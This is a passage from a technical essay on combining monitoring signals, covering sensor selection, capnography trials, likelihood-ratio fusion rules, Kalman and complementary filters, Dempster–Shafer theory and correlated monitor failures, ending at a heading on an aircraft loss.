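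With two states and two possible readings per signal, there is a simple test for whether two signals are complements in every decision problem. A reading is an alarm if it makes the bad state more likely and an all-clear if it makes the bad state less likely. The signals are complements if their readings show what Börgers and colleagues call *meaning reversal*, which means that either two alarms together leave the bad state no more likely than it was before any reading, or two all-clears together leave it no less likely.

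For example, a bank might find that fraud is more common when a card is used abroad, and also when someone has just bought a plane ticket with it. But a ticket followed by a purchase abroad may simply mean that the owner is on holiday. If the two together make fraud less likely than it was before either was seen, then each signal suggests fraud on its own but becomes evidence against it once the other is known. The coded message is similar, because the key determines whether "yes" means yes or no.

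Two signals are substitutes if having both can never make someone more certain of either state than the most convincing single reading could. For example, suppose a pulse oximeter has two alarms, one set to sound below 90% and the other below 94%. If the 90% alarm sounds, the 94% alarm adds nothing, and if the 94% alarm is silent, the 90% alarm must be silent too. Having both alarms helps identify readings between 90% and 94%, but it can't strengthen either extreme conclusion.

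Two informative signals with independent errors always fail the test for complements. An alarm has a likelihood ratio above 1, and independent likelihood ratios multiply, so two alarms are stronger evidence of the bad state than one. Two all-clears are likewise stronger evidence against it, so the reversal that the test requires cannot occur. Unless one of the signals is sometimes conclusive, they also fail the test for substitutes, because two agreeing signals support a firmer conclusion than either alone, whether they are alarms or all-clears.

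Whether such signals are worth more together therefore depends on the decision. In the earlier example of the two pressure gauges, if missing a leak and flagging an intact pipe are equally bad, one gauge cuts the mistakes from 500 to 200 per 1,000 pipes and the second adds nothing. But if the company gains one unit for each leak it digs up and loses nine for each intact pipe, it should dig only when the probability of a leak is above 90%. One alarm raises that probability to 80%, so a single gauge never justifies digging and is worth nothing. Two alarms raise it to 94%, so the company digs up 320 leaking pipes and 20 intact ones per 1,000, for a net gain of 140 units.

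The pump and valve sensors don't meet the economists' definition, even though their blind spots are completely different. A technician who has to restart the system needs to know both facts, so each sensor is worth more with the other. But if he can win a bet by stating either fact correctly, one sensor guarantees the win and the other adds nothing. The engineers' definition is easier to satisfy because it depends only on which states the signals distinguish, but it doesn't settle how valuable it is to distinguish them.

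### Choosing several signals from many

Chen and Waggoner define complements and substitutes for one decision problem at a time, without requiring the relation to hold in every decision problem. This is more useful to a team with a particular decision to make. Whether signals are complements or substitutes for that decision also determines whether the team can search for good signals step by step.

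If the signals are substitutes for the decision, each one adds less when more of the others are already in place. A team choosing a fixed number of sensors can then add the most helpful one at each step and get at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the greatest possible improvement. Chen and Waggoner prove that, for complements, no method can guarantee any fixed share of the best value without trying a number of combinations that grows exponentially with the number of signals.

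Useful combinations of signals can be hard to find. Suppose there are 40 signals, each a random 0 or 1, and the state is whether the total of 20 particular signals is odd or even. Any selection missing even one of the 20 gives no information about the state, so a team can't tell when it is close to the right combination. There are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 signals from 40, and only one works. In practice, a team needs some understanding of the system to find such a combination, for example knowing that a coded message has a key.

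Step-by-step selection also depends on what the team tries to maximise. In *State-Robust Observability Measures for Sensor Selection in Nonlinear Dynamic Systems*, Kazma, Nugroho and colleagues (2023) choose sensors for a simulated hydrogen flame using the trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries) and the logarithm of the determinant, both calculated from the nonlinear counterpart of CᵀC. The trace for a set of sensors is the sum of their individual traces, so the set with the highest trace always consists of the sensors that score highest alone.

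That makes the trace easy to maximise but a poor guide to blind spots. In the earlier aircraft example, the GPS has a trace of 1 and the airspeed sensor a trace of 2. A designer maximising the trace would install two airspeed sensors, for a total of 4, which leaves the wind unknown. The GPS and one airspeed sensor have a trace of only 3, but their determinant is 1, compared with 0 for the two airspeed sensors. Maximising the determinant therefore selects the pair that reveals both quantities.

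In nonlinear systems, the best sensors for one starting state may be poor for another. Kazma and colleagues therefore average the matrix over several plausible starting states before choosing sensors. This guards against a wrong guess about the starting state, but the chosen sensors can still perform badly in one state without the average showing it.

### Does a capnograph help sedated patients?

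The covering table gives a strong reason to add a capnograph for patients who receive oxygen. Whether those patients benefit also depends on how staff respond to the readings and whether staff would have acted in time without them.

*Capnography monitoring reduces incidence of hypoxia in older patients undergoing gastrointestinal endoscopy* (Lian, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this at three Chinese teaching hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned patients aged 65 to 79 to standard monitoring with or without capnography, and analysed 1,777 of them. All the patients were sedated with propofol and an opioid and received two litres of oxygen a minute. Stemp and Ramsay considered the oximeter an unreliable gauge of breathing at that flow. In the capnography group, staff opened the airway if the carbon dioxide wave shrank by half or disappeared, or if oxygen saturation fell below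 90%.

| Lowest saturation | Capnography | Standard monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 90–94% | 202 patients (23%) | 136 patients (15%) |
| 75–89% for less than a minute | 107 patients (12%) | 171 patients (19%) |
| Below 75%, or 75–89% for a minute or more | 8 patients (1%) | 17 patients (2%) |

The middle row was the trial's main outcome, and the groups differed by about one patient in 14. The difference in the bottom row could be due to chance (p = 0.07). If each patient appears in only one row, 317 patients in the capnography group and 324 in the standard group fell below 95%. Capnography seems to have made the drops in oxygen shallower but not much rarer, as one would expect if staff stepped in a little earlier.

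The design probably favoured capnography. Staff in both groups could respond to visible signs of poor breathing, but the only monitor reading that staff in the standard group were meant to act on was a saturation below 90%, which already counted as the outcome. An oximeter alarm set at 94% might have prevented some of the same episodes. The anaesthetists also knew which patients had capnography. The capnograph indicated that breathing had stopped in 68% of its group, but only about 21% of the standard group had a saturation below 90%. Most of these warnings therefore probably concerned patients whose saturation would not have fallen that low without capnography.

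Takimoto, Iwasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Capnographic monitoring using a novel mainstream system during endoscopic ultrasound*, found no clear benefit. All 250 patients at a Tokyo hospital wore the same capnograph, but for half of them the researchers hid the trace and silenced its alarm. Staff intervened in both groups when oxygen saturation fell below 92%, and in the group with visible capnography they also intervened after 15 seconds without a breath. Saturation fell below 90% in 26.4% of patients with visible capnography and 29.6% of the others. By a standard calculation, these results are compatible with visible capnography lowering that rate by up to 14 percentage points or raising it by up to 8, so they don't rule out a benefit as large as the one Lian and colleagues found.

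Takimoto and colleagues' patients started on room air and received oxygen only if a problem arose. Patients in *Microstream capnography during conscious sedation with midazolam for oral surgery* did not routinely receive oxygen either, and the difference was again small, with low saturation in 34.4% of patients with capnography and 39.2% without. This fits the explanation that an oximeter already reveals poor breathing in patients on room air, so a capnograph adds less. But the trials also differed in drugs, depth of sedation and type of patient, any of which could explain the results.

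Pooled results also differ. *Monitoring the Depth of Sedation During Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* cites a meta-analysis of nine trials with 3,088 patients in which capnography reduced the odds of low oxygen by 39%. Cochrane's *Use of capnography in emergency department patients being sedated for procedures* combined three trials with 1,272 patients and found no clear difference in low oxygen (risk ratio 0.89, confidence interval 0.48 to 1.63). Staff using capnographs intervened more often to help adult patients breathe, about one extra time for every 12 patients. The Cochrane reviewers suggest false alarms could be the reason.

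Adding a signal that prompts more interventions can still be worthwhile. In *The effect of capnography on the incidence of hypoxia during sedation*, a trial of 225 mildly obese patients, staff intervened for 86% of those with capnography and 30% of those without. The incidence of low oxygen was 13.4% with capnography and 30.1% without. That reduction may justify the extra interventions if most were as minor as lifting the jaw.

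There is reasonably good evidence that capnography reduces brief drops in oxygen for at least some deeply sedated patients, but much weaker evidence that it reduces serious harm. Nobody died or needed a breathing tube in either of the 2025 trials. Even severe drops in oxygen were so rare that a trial would need a little over 2,000 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the true rates are those Lian and colleagues observed.

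## Rules for combining signals

After choosing its signals, a team needs a *fusion* rule to turn several readings into one estimate or decision. Two monitors with different blind spots can catch 90% of bad cases under one simple rule and less than 5% under another. Different rules suit alarms, numerical measurements, and evidence that only narrows down the possible states.

### Adding up the evidence from alarms

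Suppose several monitors each raise an alarm or stay silent, and monitor i has detection rate Dᵢ and false-alarm rate Fᵢ. An alarm from it has a likelihood ratio of Dᵢ ÷ Fᵢ, and silence has a ratio of (1 − Dᵢ) ÷ (1 − Fᵢ). If the monitors' errors are independent within each state, a condition called *conditional independence*, we can multiply the ratios. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

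total evidence = Σ log(Dᵢ ÷ Fᵢ) over monitors that raise an alarm + Σ log((1 − Dᵢ) ÷ (1 − Fᵢ)) over silent monitors

Chair and Varshney published this rule in 1986. The combined system raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. To minimise the expected cost of mistakes, the threshold should be the logarithm of

(probability of harmless ÷ probability of bad) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

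For example, suppose a monitor has 80% detection and 5% false alarms. With logarithms to base 2, its alarm adds 4 to the total and its silence subtracts 2.25. The water company's pressure gauge has 80% detection and 20% false alarms, so its alarm adds 2 and its silence subtracts 2. If the monitor raises an alarm and the gauge stays silent, the total is +2, so these readings are four times as probable in a bad case as in a harmless one. If only the gauge raises an alarm, the total is −0.25, which is very weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

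*Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) describes the rule as a weighted sum that gives more reliable sensors larger weights. Because the rule is a sum, sensors can calculate it without a central computer by repeatedly exchanging and averaging values with their neighbours. If all the monitors have the same error rates, every alarm has the same weight, so the system only has to count alarms.

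The signals can be quite different. *Heart Rate Variability and Respiration Signal as Diagnostic Tools* (2016) applies the rule to detectors of blood infection in newborns. *Active Authentication on Mobile Devices* (2015) applies it to writing style, app use, web browsing and location to judge whether a phone is still in its owner's hands.

The rule's main practical weakness is that it requires known error rates. Detection rates are especially hard to measure when bad cases are rare. *Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability* (2013) describes two common ways around this. One is to count alarms and ignore the sensors' performance. The other is to assume that the false-alarm rates are known and treat the detection rate as an unknown in the test.

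An estimated rate of zero is particularly dangerous. The water company's inspector has never reported a puddle above an intact pipe, so one report from him has an infinite estimated likelihood ratio and would outweigh any number of silent gauges. But if the company has checked only 100 intact pipes, his true false-alarm rate could easily be as high as 3%. The ratio would then be about 17, and a few silent gauges could outweigh it.

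### Why a likelihood-ratio threshold is best

When a team limits the false-alarm rate, no rule within that limit has a higher detection rate than one that raises an alarm whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds a suitable threshold. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved this result, known as the *Neyman–Pearson lemma*, in 1933.

Adding a combination of readings to the list that triggers an alarm raises the false alarm rate by the probability of that combination in a harmless case. It also raises the detection rate by the combination's probability in a bad case. The likelihood ratio is the detection gained per unit of false alarm rate, so the team should start with the combination that has the highest ratio and work down until the false alarm rate reaches the limit.

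With two independent monitors that each have 80% detection and 5% false alarms, there are three combinations to consider:

| Alarms raised | Share of bad cases | Share of harmless cases | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 64% | 0.25% | 256 |
| Exactly one | 32% | 9.5% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 4% | 90.25% | 0.04 |

An AND rule raises an alarm only if both monitors do, so it has a detection rate of 64% and a false-alarm rate of 0.25%. An OR rule raises an alarm if at least one does, so its rates are 96% and 9.75%. Both are likelihood-ratio rules with different thresholds, so the lemma gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

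The choice between AND and OR depends on how common bad cases are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. Among 10,000 cases of which 100 are bad, AND catches 64 bad cases with about 25 false alarms, and OR catches 96 with about 965. Switching from AND to OR therefore adds about 29 false alarms for each extra bad case caught, which is worthwhile if missing a bad case is more than 29 times as harmful as a false alarm.

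*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) presents a limit on false alarms as a solution when the information required by Chair and Varshney's rule is missing. The limit removes the need to know the costs and how common bad cases are, but the monitors' error rates are still needed because the likelihood ratio depends on them.

### OR and AND when blind spots differ

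So far, each monitor has been equally likely to catch any bad case. Now suppose that half the bad cases are of type A and half are of type B. Monitor 1 catches 90% of type A and 5% of type B, and monitor 2 does the reverse. Each still raises false alarms in 5% of harmless cases. Monitor 1 therefore raises an alarm equally often for type B and harmless cases, so those two kinds of case are a confused pair for monitor 1.

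| Rule | Type A caught | Type B caught | All bad cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor 1 alone | 90% | 5% | 47.5% | 5% |
| Monitor 2 alone | 5% | 90% | 47.5% | 5% |
| OR | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 9.75% |
| AND | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.25% |

The OR rule nearly doubles both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, but the team couldn't get the same detection rate by making one monitor more sensitive. At a false-alarm rate of 9.75%, monitor 1 would catch only 9.75% of type B cases, so even if it caught every type A case, it would catch less than 55% of bad cases overall.

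The AND rule does badly because it lets each monitor block alarms about problems it can't detect. The rule is a sensible way to reduce false alarms when both monitors can detect every kind of bad case.

Adding log-likelihood ratios can also go wrong here if the team uses only the average detection rate of 47.5%. The monitors' errors are independent within each type but not across all bad cases. If monitor 1 misses a bad case, the case is probably type B, so monitor 2 will probably catch it. Multiplying the average likelihood ratios gives 5.3 when exactly one monitor raises an alarm and 90 when both do, but the true ratios are 9.1 and 18.

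If the team's threshold is a ratio of 6, a lone alarm never reaches it under the mistaken calculation. The system then behaves like an AND rule and catches 4.5% of bad cases, instead of the 90.5% it would catch with the correct calculation. The team can avoid this by calculating the probability of the readings for each type separately, then averaging these probabilities, weighted by how common each type is.

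### How votes and averages bury a signal

OR, AND and majority voting all raise an alarm when at least k of n monitors do, with different values of k. A majority vote often works very well for redundant monitors. The table shows three monitors, each with a 5% false alarm rate, first when each catches 80% of bad cases and then for a problem that only one of them can detect.

| Rule | All three catch 80% | One catches 90%, two catch 5% | False alarms |
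|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 99% | 91% | 14% |
| Majority | 90% | 9% | 0.7% |
| AND | 51% | 0.2% | 0.01% |

In the first case, the majority vote detects more than a single monitor would and raises fewer false alarms. In the second, the two blind monitors outvote the one that can detect the problem. Adding two more blind monitors would reduce the majority vote's detection rate further, to about 1%.

Averaging scores can hide a strong warning from a single monitor. Suppose four monitors give suspicion scores between 0 and 1, and a case gets 0.95 from one and 0.05 from each of the others. Its average is 0.275. A slightly unusual but harmless case that gets 0.3 from every monitor has a higher average, so it ranks as more suspicious.

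Averages do help when a problem raises many scores a little. Imagine nine scores with independent, normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The thresholds below all give a 5% false-alarm rate:

| Rule | One score rises by 3 | All nine scores rise by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score above a threshold | 26% caught | 91% caught |
| Highest score above a threshold | 69% caught | 44% caught |

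A team that expects both kinds of problem can use both rules and give each half of the allowed false alarms. It would then catch at least 60% of the problems that affect one score and at least 85% of those that affect all nine, with no more than 5% false alarms. Detection would be about nine percentage points lower for the first kind and about six lower for the second than with the best rule for that kind.

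### What is lost when monitors report only alarms

*Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of fusion. *Data fusion* combines raw readings. *Feature fusion* extracts useful quantities from each sensor's readings, then combines those quantities centrally. In *decision fusion*, each sensor makes its own decision and a central step combines only the decisions.

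Battery-powered wireless sensors have good reason to send decisions instead of raw data, because decisions are much smaller. But decisions don't show how strong the evidence was. We can estimate the loss with the two monitors from before, each with 80% detection and 5% false alarms. We assume each monitor produces a normally distributed score with the same spread in both states, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The detection rates below are for an overall false-alarm rate of 5%.

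| What the system uses | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| One monitor | 80% |
| Alarms from two monitors, original thresholds | 80% |
| Alarms from two monitors, thresholds reset for the pair | 92% |
| Sum of the two scores | 97% |

With the original thresholds, the system can meet the 5% limit by raising an alarm whenever both monitors do and half the time when only one does. This is no better than ignoring one monitor. Making both monitors more sensitive and using an AND rule brings detection to 92%. Making both less sensitive and using an OR rule brings it to 91%.

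Adding the scores is better than combining alarms, because two scores just below the alarm threshold can together be strong evidence. No rule for combining alarms can recover this information. Even Chair and Varshney's rule is optimal only for the alarms it receives. Sending scores rounded to a few levels is a compromise that preserves some of the information.

The loss is greater when the evidence lies in the relation between signals. If each ear in the earlier example reports only whether there is a hiss, the delay between them that reveals the hiss's direction is lost. Similarly, nobody can subtract the fan noise from the voice recording if each microphone outputs only a yes or a no.

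Besides costing less, decision fusion lets a team replace one monitor without redesigning the others, and lets a person see which monitor raised an alarm. Raw data fusion needs well-synchronised readings and a reliable model of how they vary together, which usually takes more data to build. Abdelkader and colleagues note that in vehicles, too, combining final outputs keeps a system modular but can miss interactions between sensors.

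### Adding information about numbers

When the state consists of numbers, the fusion rule should return an estimate and its uncertainty. For a single number, the standard method weights each reading by the inverse of its error variance. If one thermometer has a variance of 1 and another a variance of 4, their weights are 80% and 20%. The inverse variances, 1 and 0.25, add up to 1.25, so the combined variance is 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8.

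For several numbers, an *information matrix* takes the place of the inverse variance. A sensor with readings y = Cx and error variance σ² has the information matrix

J = CᵀC ÷ σ²

If the sensors' errors are independent, their matrices add. A *singular* matrix has no inverse, which here means that the sensor cannot detect some change in the state. The sum of two singular matrices can have an inverse, which gives the variances of the combined estimate.

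In the aircraft example, the state is the ground speed v and the tailwind w, and we can assume that both instruments have an error variance of 1. The GPS has C = (1, 0) and the airspeed sensor has C = (1, −1). With semicolons separating the rows of each matrix:

J(GPS) = [1, 0; 0, 0]

J(airspeed) = [1, −1; −1, 1]

J(both) = [2, −1; −1, 1]

Each instrument's matrix is singular (its determinant is 0), but the sum of the matrices has the inverse [1, 1; 1, 2]. The diagonal entries are the variances, 1 for ground speed and 2 for wind. The wind estimate is less certain because it is the difference between two readings, each with its own error.

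To get the estimate, we multiply each sensor's Cᵀ by its reading, divide by the sensor's variance, and add the results. A GPS reading of 100 knots gives (100, 0) and an airspeed reading of 120 gives (120, −120), for a total of (220, −120). Multiplying this by the inverse matrix gives (100, −20), the same ground speed and headwind as before.

The same calculation shows what a third instrument would do:

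| Instruments | Variance of ground speed | Variance of wind |
|---|---|---|
| GPS and airspeed sensor | 1 | 2 |
| Two GPS receivers and airspeed sensor | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| GPS and two airspeed sensors | 1 | 1.5 |

A second GPS receiver is the better addition here, since it improves the wind estimate just as much and the ground speed as well.

This method requires the variances to be correct and the errors to average to zero. With the biased airspeed sensor from the earlier example, the wind estimate is wrong by 20 knots, but its stated standard deviation is still about 1.4 knots. The errors must also be independent, because the method would treat a repeated copy of one reading as new information.

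### The Kalman filter

A *Kalman filter* applies this idea to a system that changes over time. It alternates between a prediction step, which uses a model of the system to move the last estimate forward, and an update step, which corrects the prediction with a new reading.

Engineers often use it to combine GPS with *inertial navigation*, which calculates movement from accelerometers and gyroscopes. Inertial sensors take readings many times a second and need no outside signal, but their errors build up. An accelerometer that reads 0.01 m/s² too high puts the calculated position off by 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten. GPS errors are larger from moment to moment but don't keep growing, though the signal may disappear in a tunnel.

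Consider a train on a straight track. The filter's current estimate puts it 1,000 metres along the track at 50 m/s, with variances of 3 for position and 1 for speed. The errors in the two estimates are unrelated for now. One cycle, lasting one second, goes as follows:

1. **Prediction.** The accelerometer reads 2 m/s². The predicted speed is 50 + 2 = 52 m/s, and the predicted position is 1,000 + 50 + 1 = 1,051 metres.
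2. **Uncertainty of the prediction.** Not knowing the speed exactly makes the position less certain, so its variance rises from 3 to 4. The errors are now related, with a covariance of 1, because a train that is faster than estimated is also further along. The filter adds an allowance for accelerometer error, which is small enough to ignore in this example.
3. **Comparison.** GPS gives a position of 1,056 metres with an error variance of 16. This is 5 metres beyond the prediction.
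4. **Update.** The filter moves its position estimate by a share of the difference, 4 ÷ (4 + 16) = 0.2, to 1,052 metres. It changes the speed by 1 ÷ (4 + 16) = 0.05 for each metre of difference, to 52.25 m/s.
5. **Uncertainty of the update.** The position variance falls to 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The next cycle starts from the new estimates and variances.

The update again adds information. The prediction contributes 1 ÷ 4 and the GPS reading 1 ÷ 16, which sum to 0.3125, so the combined variance is 1 ÷ 0.3125, or 3.2. The GPS position also improves the speed estimate because the model links errors in position and speed.

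If the train enters a tunnel, the filter can keep predicting its position without GPS. After ten seconds the estimate has a standard deviation of about 10 metres, so when GPS returns, the filter gives the new readings much more weight than before. Engineers can also add the accelerometer's bias to the filter's state. A constant bias makes the predicted position drift away from the GPS readings in a recognisable way, so the filter can estimate the bias and subtract it.

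If the model is linear and its noise variances are correct, no linear rule has a smaller average squared error than the Kalman filter. But if an engineer combining GPS with an accelerometer sets the allowance for accelerometer error too low, the filter's calculated variance becomes so small that the filter gives GPS almost no weight, even as the true error grows. For nonlinear systems, a common variant replaces the model with a linear approximation around the current estimate, which works poorly if that estimate is far from the truth.

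### The complementary filter

A simpler rule can combine a drifting sensor with a noisy one. A drone, for example, needs an estimate of its tilt. A gyroscope measures how fast the tilt is changing, and adding up its readings gives a smooth estimate that slowly drifts. An accelerometer can also measure tilt, because it senses the direction of gravity. It doesn't drift, but vibration makes it noisy.

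A *complementary filter* combines them at each step:

new tilt = α × (old tilt + gyroscope rate × time step) + (1 − α) × tilt sensor reading

With α = 0.98 and 100 steps per second, the estimate follows the gyroscope over short periods and the tilt sensor over longer ones. The crossover time is α × time step ÷ (1 − α), or about half a second. The filter is called complementary because one part passes fast changes from the gyroscope, the other passes slow changes from the tilt sensor, and together they pass a true change in tilt at full strength.

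If the gyroscope reads 1 degree per second too high, an angle estimated from it alone is off by 60 degrees after a minute. In the filter, the error levels off at 0.49 degrees because each step removes a small fraction of it. The filter also reduces independent noise in the tilt sensor by a factor of ten, for example from 2 degrees to 0.2. Raising α to 0.995 would halve the remaining noise to 0.1 degrees but let the error from the gyroscope reach 2 degrees.

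A Kalman filter with constant noise levels eventually settles on constant weights too. With a complementary filter, the engineer chooses the weight by hand instead of calculating it, and the weight stays the same even when one sensor becomes unreliable. For example, on a long turn with a sideways acceleration of one tenth of gravity, the tilt sensor is wrong by nearly 6 degrees. The turn lasts much longer than half a second, so the filter follows the wrong reading.

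### Dempster–Shafer theory

A probability of 50% can describe a coin tested thousands of times or a question about which nobody has any evidence. *Dempster–Shafer theory* distinguishes between these cases. Arthur Dempster developed the mathematics in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a theory of evidence in a 1976 book. Researchers in artificial intelligence took it up in 1981.

The theory distributes a total *mass* of 1 over sets of states. Mass on a set supports the claim that the true state is in that set, without favouring any member. Complete ignorance is a mass of 1 on the set of all states. The *belief* in a claim is the total mass on sets that imply it, and its *plausibility* is the total mass on sets compatible with it.

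Suppose a witness says that a tree fell on a car, and there is a 90% chance that she is reliable. If she is reliable, the tree fell, but if she isn't, we learn nothing from her statement. The claim that a tree fell then has a belief of 0.9 and a plausibility of 1, while the claim that no tree fell has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.1. In *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl discusses this example to defend his view that belief is the probability that the evidence proves a claim.

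This framework can represent blind spots. In the hospital example, suppose there is a 90% chance that the capnograph is working properly. A normal reading then puts a mass of 0.9 on the set {healthy, poisoned} and 0.1 on the set of all three states. A normal reading from an equally reliable CO-oximeter puts 0.9 on {healthy, breathing too little} and 0.1 on the set of all three.

*Dempster's rule* combines them by multiplying each mass from one source by each mass from the other, and assigning the product to the states that the two sets share:

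| | CO-oximeter: {healthy, breathing too little} (0.9) | CO-oximeter: any state (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Capnograph: {healthy, poisoned} (0.9) | Healthy: 0.81 | {healthy, poisoned}: 0.09 |
| Capnograph: any state (0.1) | {healthy, breathing too little}: 0.09 | Any state: 0.01 |

The belief that the patient is healthy is 0.81. The belief in poisoning is 0, but its plausibility is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, because the CO-oximeter may be broken. This method intersects preimages, as in the first section, but also allows for unreliable instruments.

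Dempster's rule requires independent sources. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected that Bayesian probability at least gives a method for deciding whether data are independent, whereas Shafer's theory did not. In *MathTheoryofEvidence turns 40*, Shafer answers that Bayesian reasoning relies on the same intuitive judgement, because the mathematics doesn't specify when to apply it. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't help a team decide whether two particular monitors are independent.

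### Zadeh's objection

Sometimes two sets have no state in common. Dempster's rule discards the mass in such conflicts and scales up what remains so that it adds to 1. In 1979 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh used an example with two doctors to argue that this scaling can give absurd results. In the version by Dezert, Tchamova and Han, in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, the doctors report:

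| | Meningitis | Concussion | Brain tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Doctor 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A brain tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, and multiplying the values they assign to it gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The rule discards the other 0.99 as conflict and scales the remaining 0.01 up to 1. The combined result therefore treats a tumour as certain, although both doctors thought it unlikely.

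*A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (Zadeh, 1986) recasts the theory in terms of databases. Its example is a table of people in which some entries are sets, such as an age between 20 and 25. Belief is the share of people who certainly match a query, and plausibility is the share who might. *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Zadeh and Ralescu, 2013), a short text from the 1980s, treats two sources as two columns of such a table. It concludes that one can combine the sources only if some table exists in which the two entries overlap in every row. No such table exists for the two doctors, because every row in which doctor 1 lists meningitis would contain a contradiction.

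Yen (2013) replied in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* with a different database model, in which masses are conditional distributions. He argued that Zadeh's condition doesn't restrict Dempster's rule in that model.

Another reply is that the doctors' reports are at fault. Doctor 1 assigns a mass of 0 to concussion, which means ruling it out completely, and doctor 2 does the same with meningitis. If both are right, only a tumour remains. Multiplying the two reports as Bayesian probabilities, with all three illnesses equally likely beforehand, also makes a tumour certain. If each doctor instead assigns 89% to their preferred diagnosis, 10% to a tumour and 1% to the diagnosis they reject, both methods assign only 36% to a tumour.

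A related remedy is *discounting*, which moves part of each source's mass to the set of all states in case the source is wrong. With a 10% discount for each doctor, belief in a tumour falls from 1 to 0.13, and meningitis and concussion get 0.41 each. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that discounting doesn't fix the rule when conflict remains high, and that there is no theory for determining beforehand when to trust the result.

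*Zadeh Example* reports that Haenni blamed the modelling in a 2005 paper, and it offers a new model that assumes each doctor considered only two illnesses and at least one doctor is right. With Zadeh's original figures of 0.99 and 0.01, this model assigns a mass of 0.98 to "meningitis or concussion" and a plausibility of only 0.02 to a tumour. *DSmT* answers that Haenni solved a modified example and left Zadeh's original unsolved. That is true, but anyone combining real evidence should change a model that rules out a possible illness.

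Dezert and colleagues tried to settle the matter with an electrical circuit. They represented each doctor as a set of currents through three lamps, with most of the current going to the lamp for that doctor's favoured diagnosis. With both sets connected, the meningitis and concussion lamps each received about 45% of the current and the tumour lamp about 10%. They concluded that nature contradicts Dempster's rule. But the results for the combined circuit came from simulation software, and because the currents in this circuit add, it was bound to produce an average. The result therefore doesn't show whether averaging is the right way to combine evidence. Averaging also fails to raise confidence when independent sources agree, so two sources that each give a diagnosis 80% still give it only 80% together.

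Other rules do different things with the conflicting 0.99. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* and *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* compare several of them on the same example:

| Rule | Treatment of the conflict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | Discards it and scales up the rest | Tumour 1 |
| Smets | Keeps it as a sign that the true illness may not be on the list | Tumour 0.01, none of the three 0.99 |
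| Yager | Treats it as complete ignorance | Tumour 0.01, any of the three 0.99 |
| Dubois and Prade | Assigns it to "one or the other" of the conflicting diagnoses | Tumour 0.01, meningitis or concussion 0.81, two other pairs 0.09 each |

For monitoring, Smets's rule has the advantage of keeping the disagreement visible. If two supposedly reliable monitors conflict this strongly, at least one is probably wrong, or the list of states is incomplete. A team that uses Dempster's rule should therefore record the amount of conflict before the scaling removes it.

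## Signals that fail together and signals that disagree

Most of the calculations so far assumed that monitors make mistakes independently. If two monitors each miss 10% of bad cases, they would then both miss only 1% of them. In practice, one event or shared flaw can make several signals wrong at once. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, and it can make the rate of joint misses several times higher.

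### How often two monitors miss the same case

For each bad case, let X₁ be 1 if monitor 1 misses it and 0 if monitor 1 catches it, and define X₂ the same way for monitor 2. The averages of X₁ and X₂ over the bad cases are the miss rates m₁ and m₂. The product X₁X₂ is 1 only when both monitors miss, so its average is the joint miss rate.

The covariance of two variables is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so the joint miss rate is m₁m₂ plus the covariance. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 with probability m and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)). Therefore:

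joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If two monitors each miss 10% of bad cases and the correlation between their misses is ρ = 0.3, both miss the same case 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 3.7% of the time. An OR rule, which flags a case if either monitor does, therefore misses 3.7% of bad cases, nearly four times the 1% expected if their misses were independent.

| Miss rate of each monitor | Both miss, independent | Both miss, ρ = 0.1 | Both miss, ρ = 0.3 |
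|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.31% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

The same correlation increases joint misses by a larger factor when the individual monitors miss less often. In the bottom row, a correlation of 0.3 makes joint misses 300 times as common as independence predicts. Adding the second monitor cuts misses to about a third, whereas an independent one would cut them to a thousandth.

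Adding more monitors may not solve this. Suppose each monitor of a certain design misses 10% of bad cases, including 3% that every monitor of that design misses, and the rest of their misses are independent. Then 3.5% of bad cases get past two such monitors, and 3.0% get past five. If all their misses were independent, 0.001% would get past five.

Misses can also be negatively correlated, so two monitors with complementary blind spots can miss fewer bad cases together than two independent monitors with the same miss rates. The two monitors from the previous section, each nearly blind to a different type of bad case, both had a miss rate of 52.5%. If their misses were independent, both monitors would miss 28% of bad cases, but they both miss only 9.5%, a correlation of about −0.7.

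The formula also applies to false alarms. If two monitors each have a 5% false-alarm rate and ρ = 0.3 among harmless cases, an AND rule raises false alarms in 1.7% of those cases, compared with 0.25% if the monitors were independent.

Measuring ρ takes many cases known to be bad. In 100 such cases, two monitors with 10% miss rates should both miss about one if their misses are independent and about four if ρ = 0.3. Those counts are too small to tell apart reliably.

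### The loss of flight 888T

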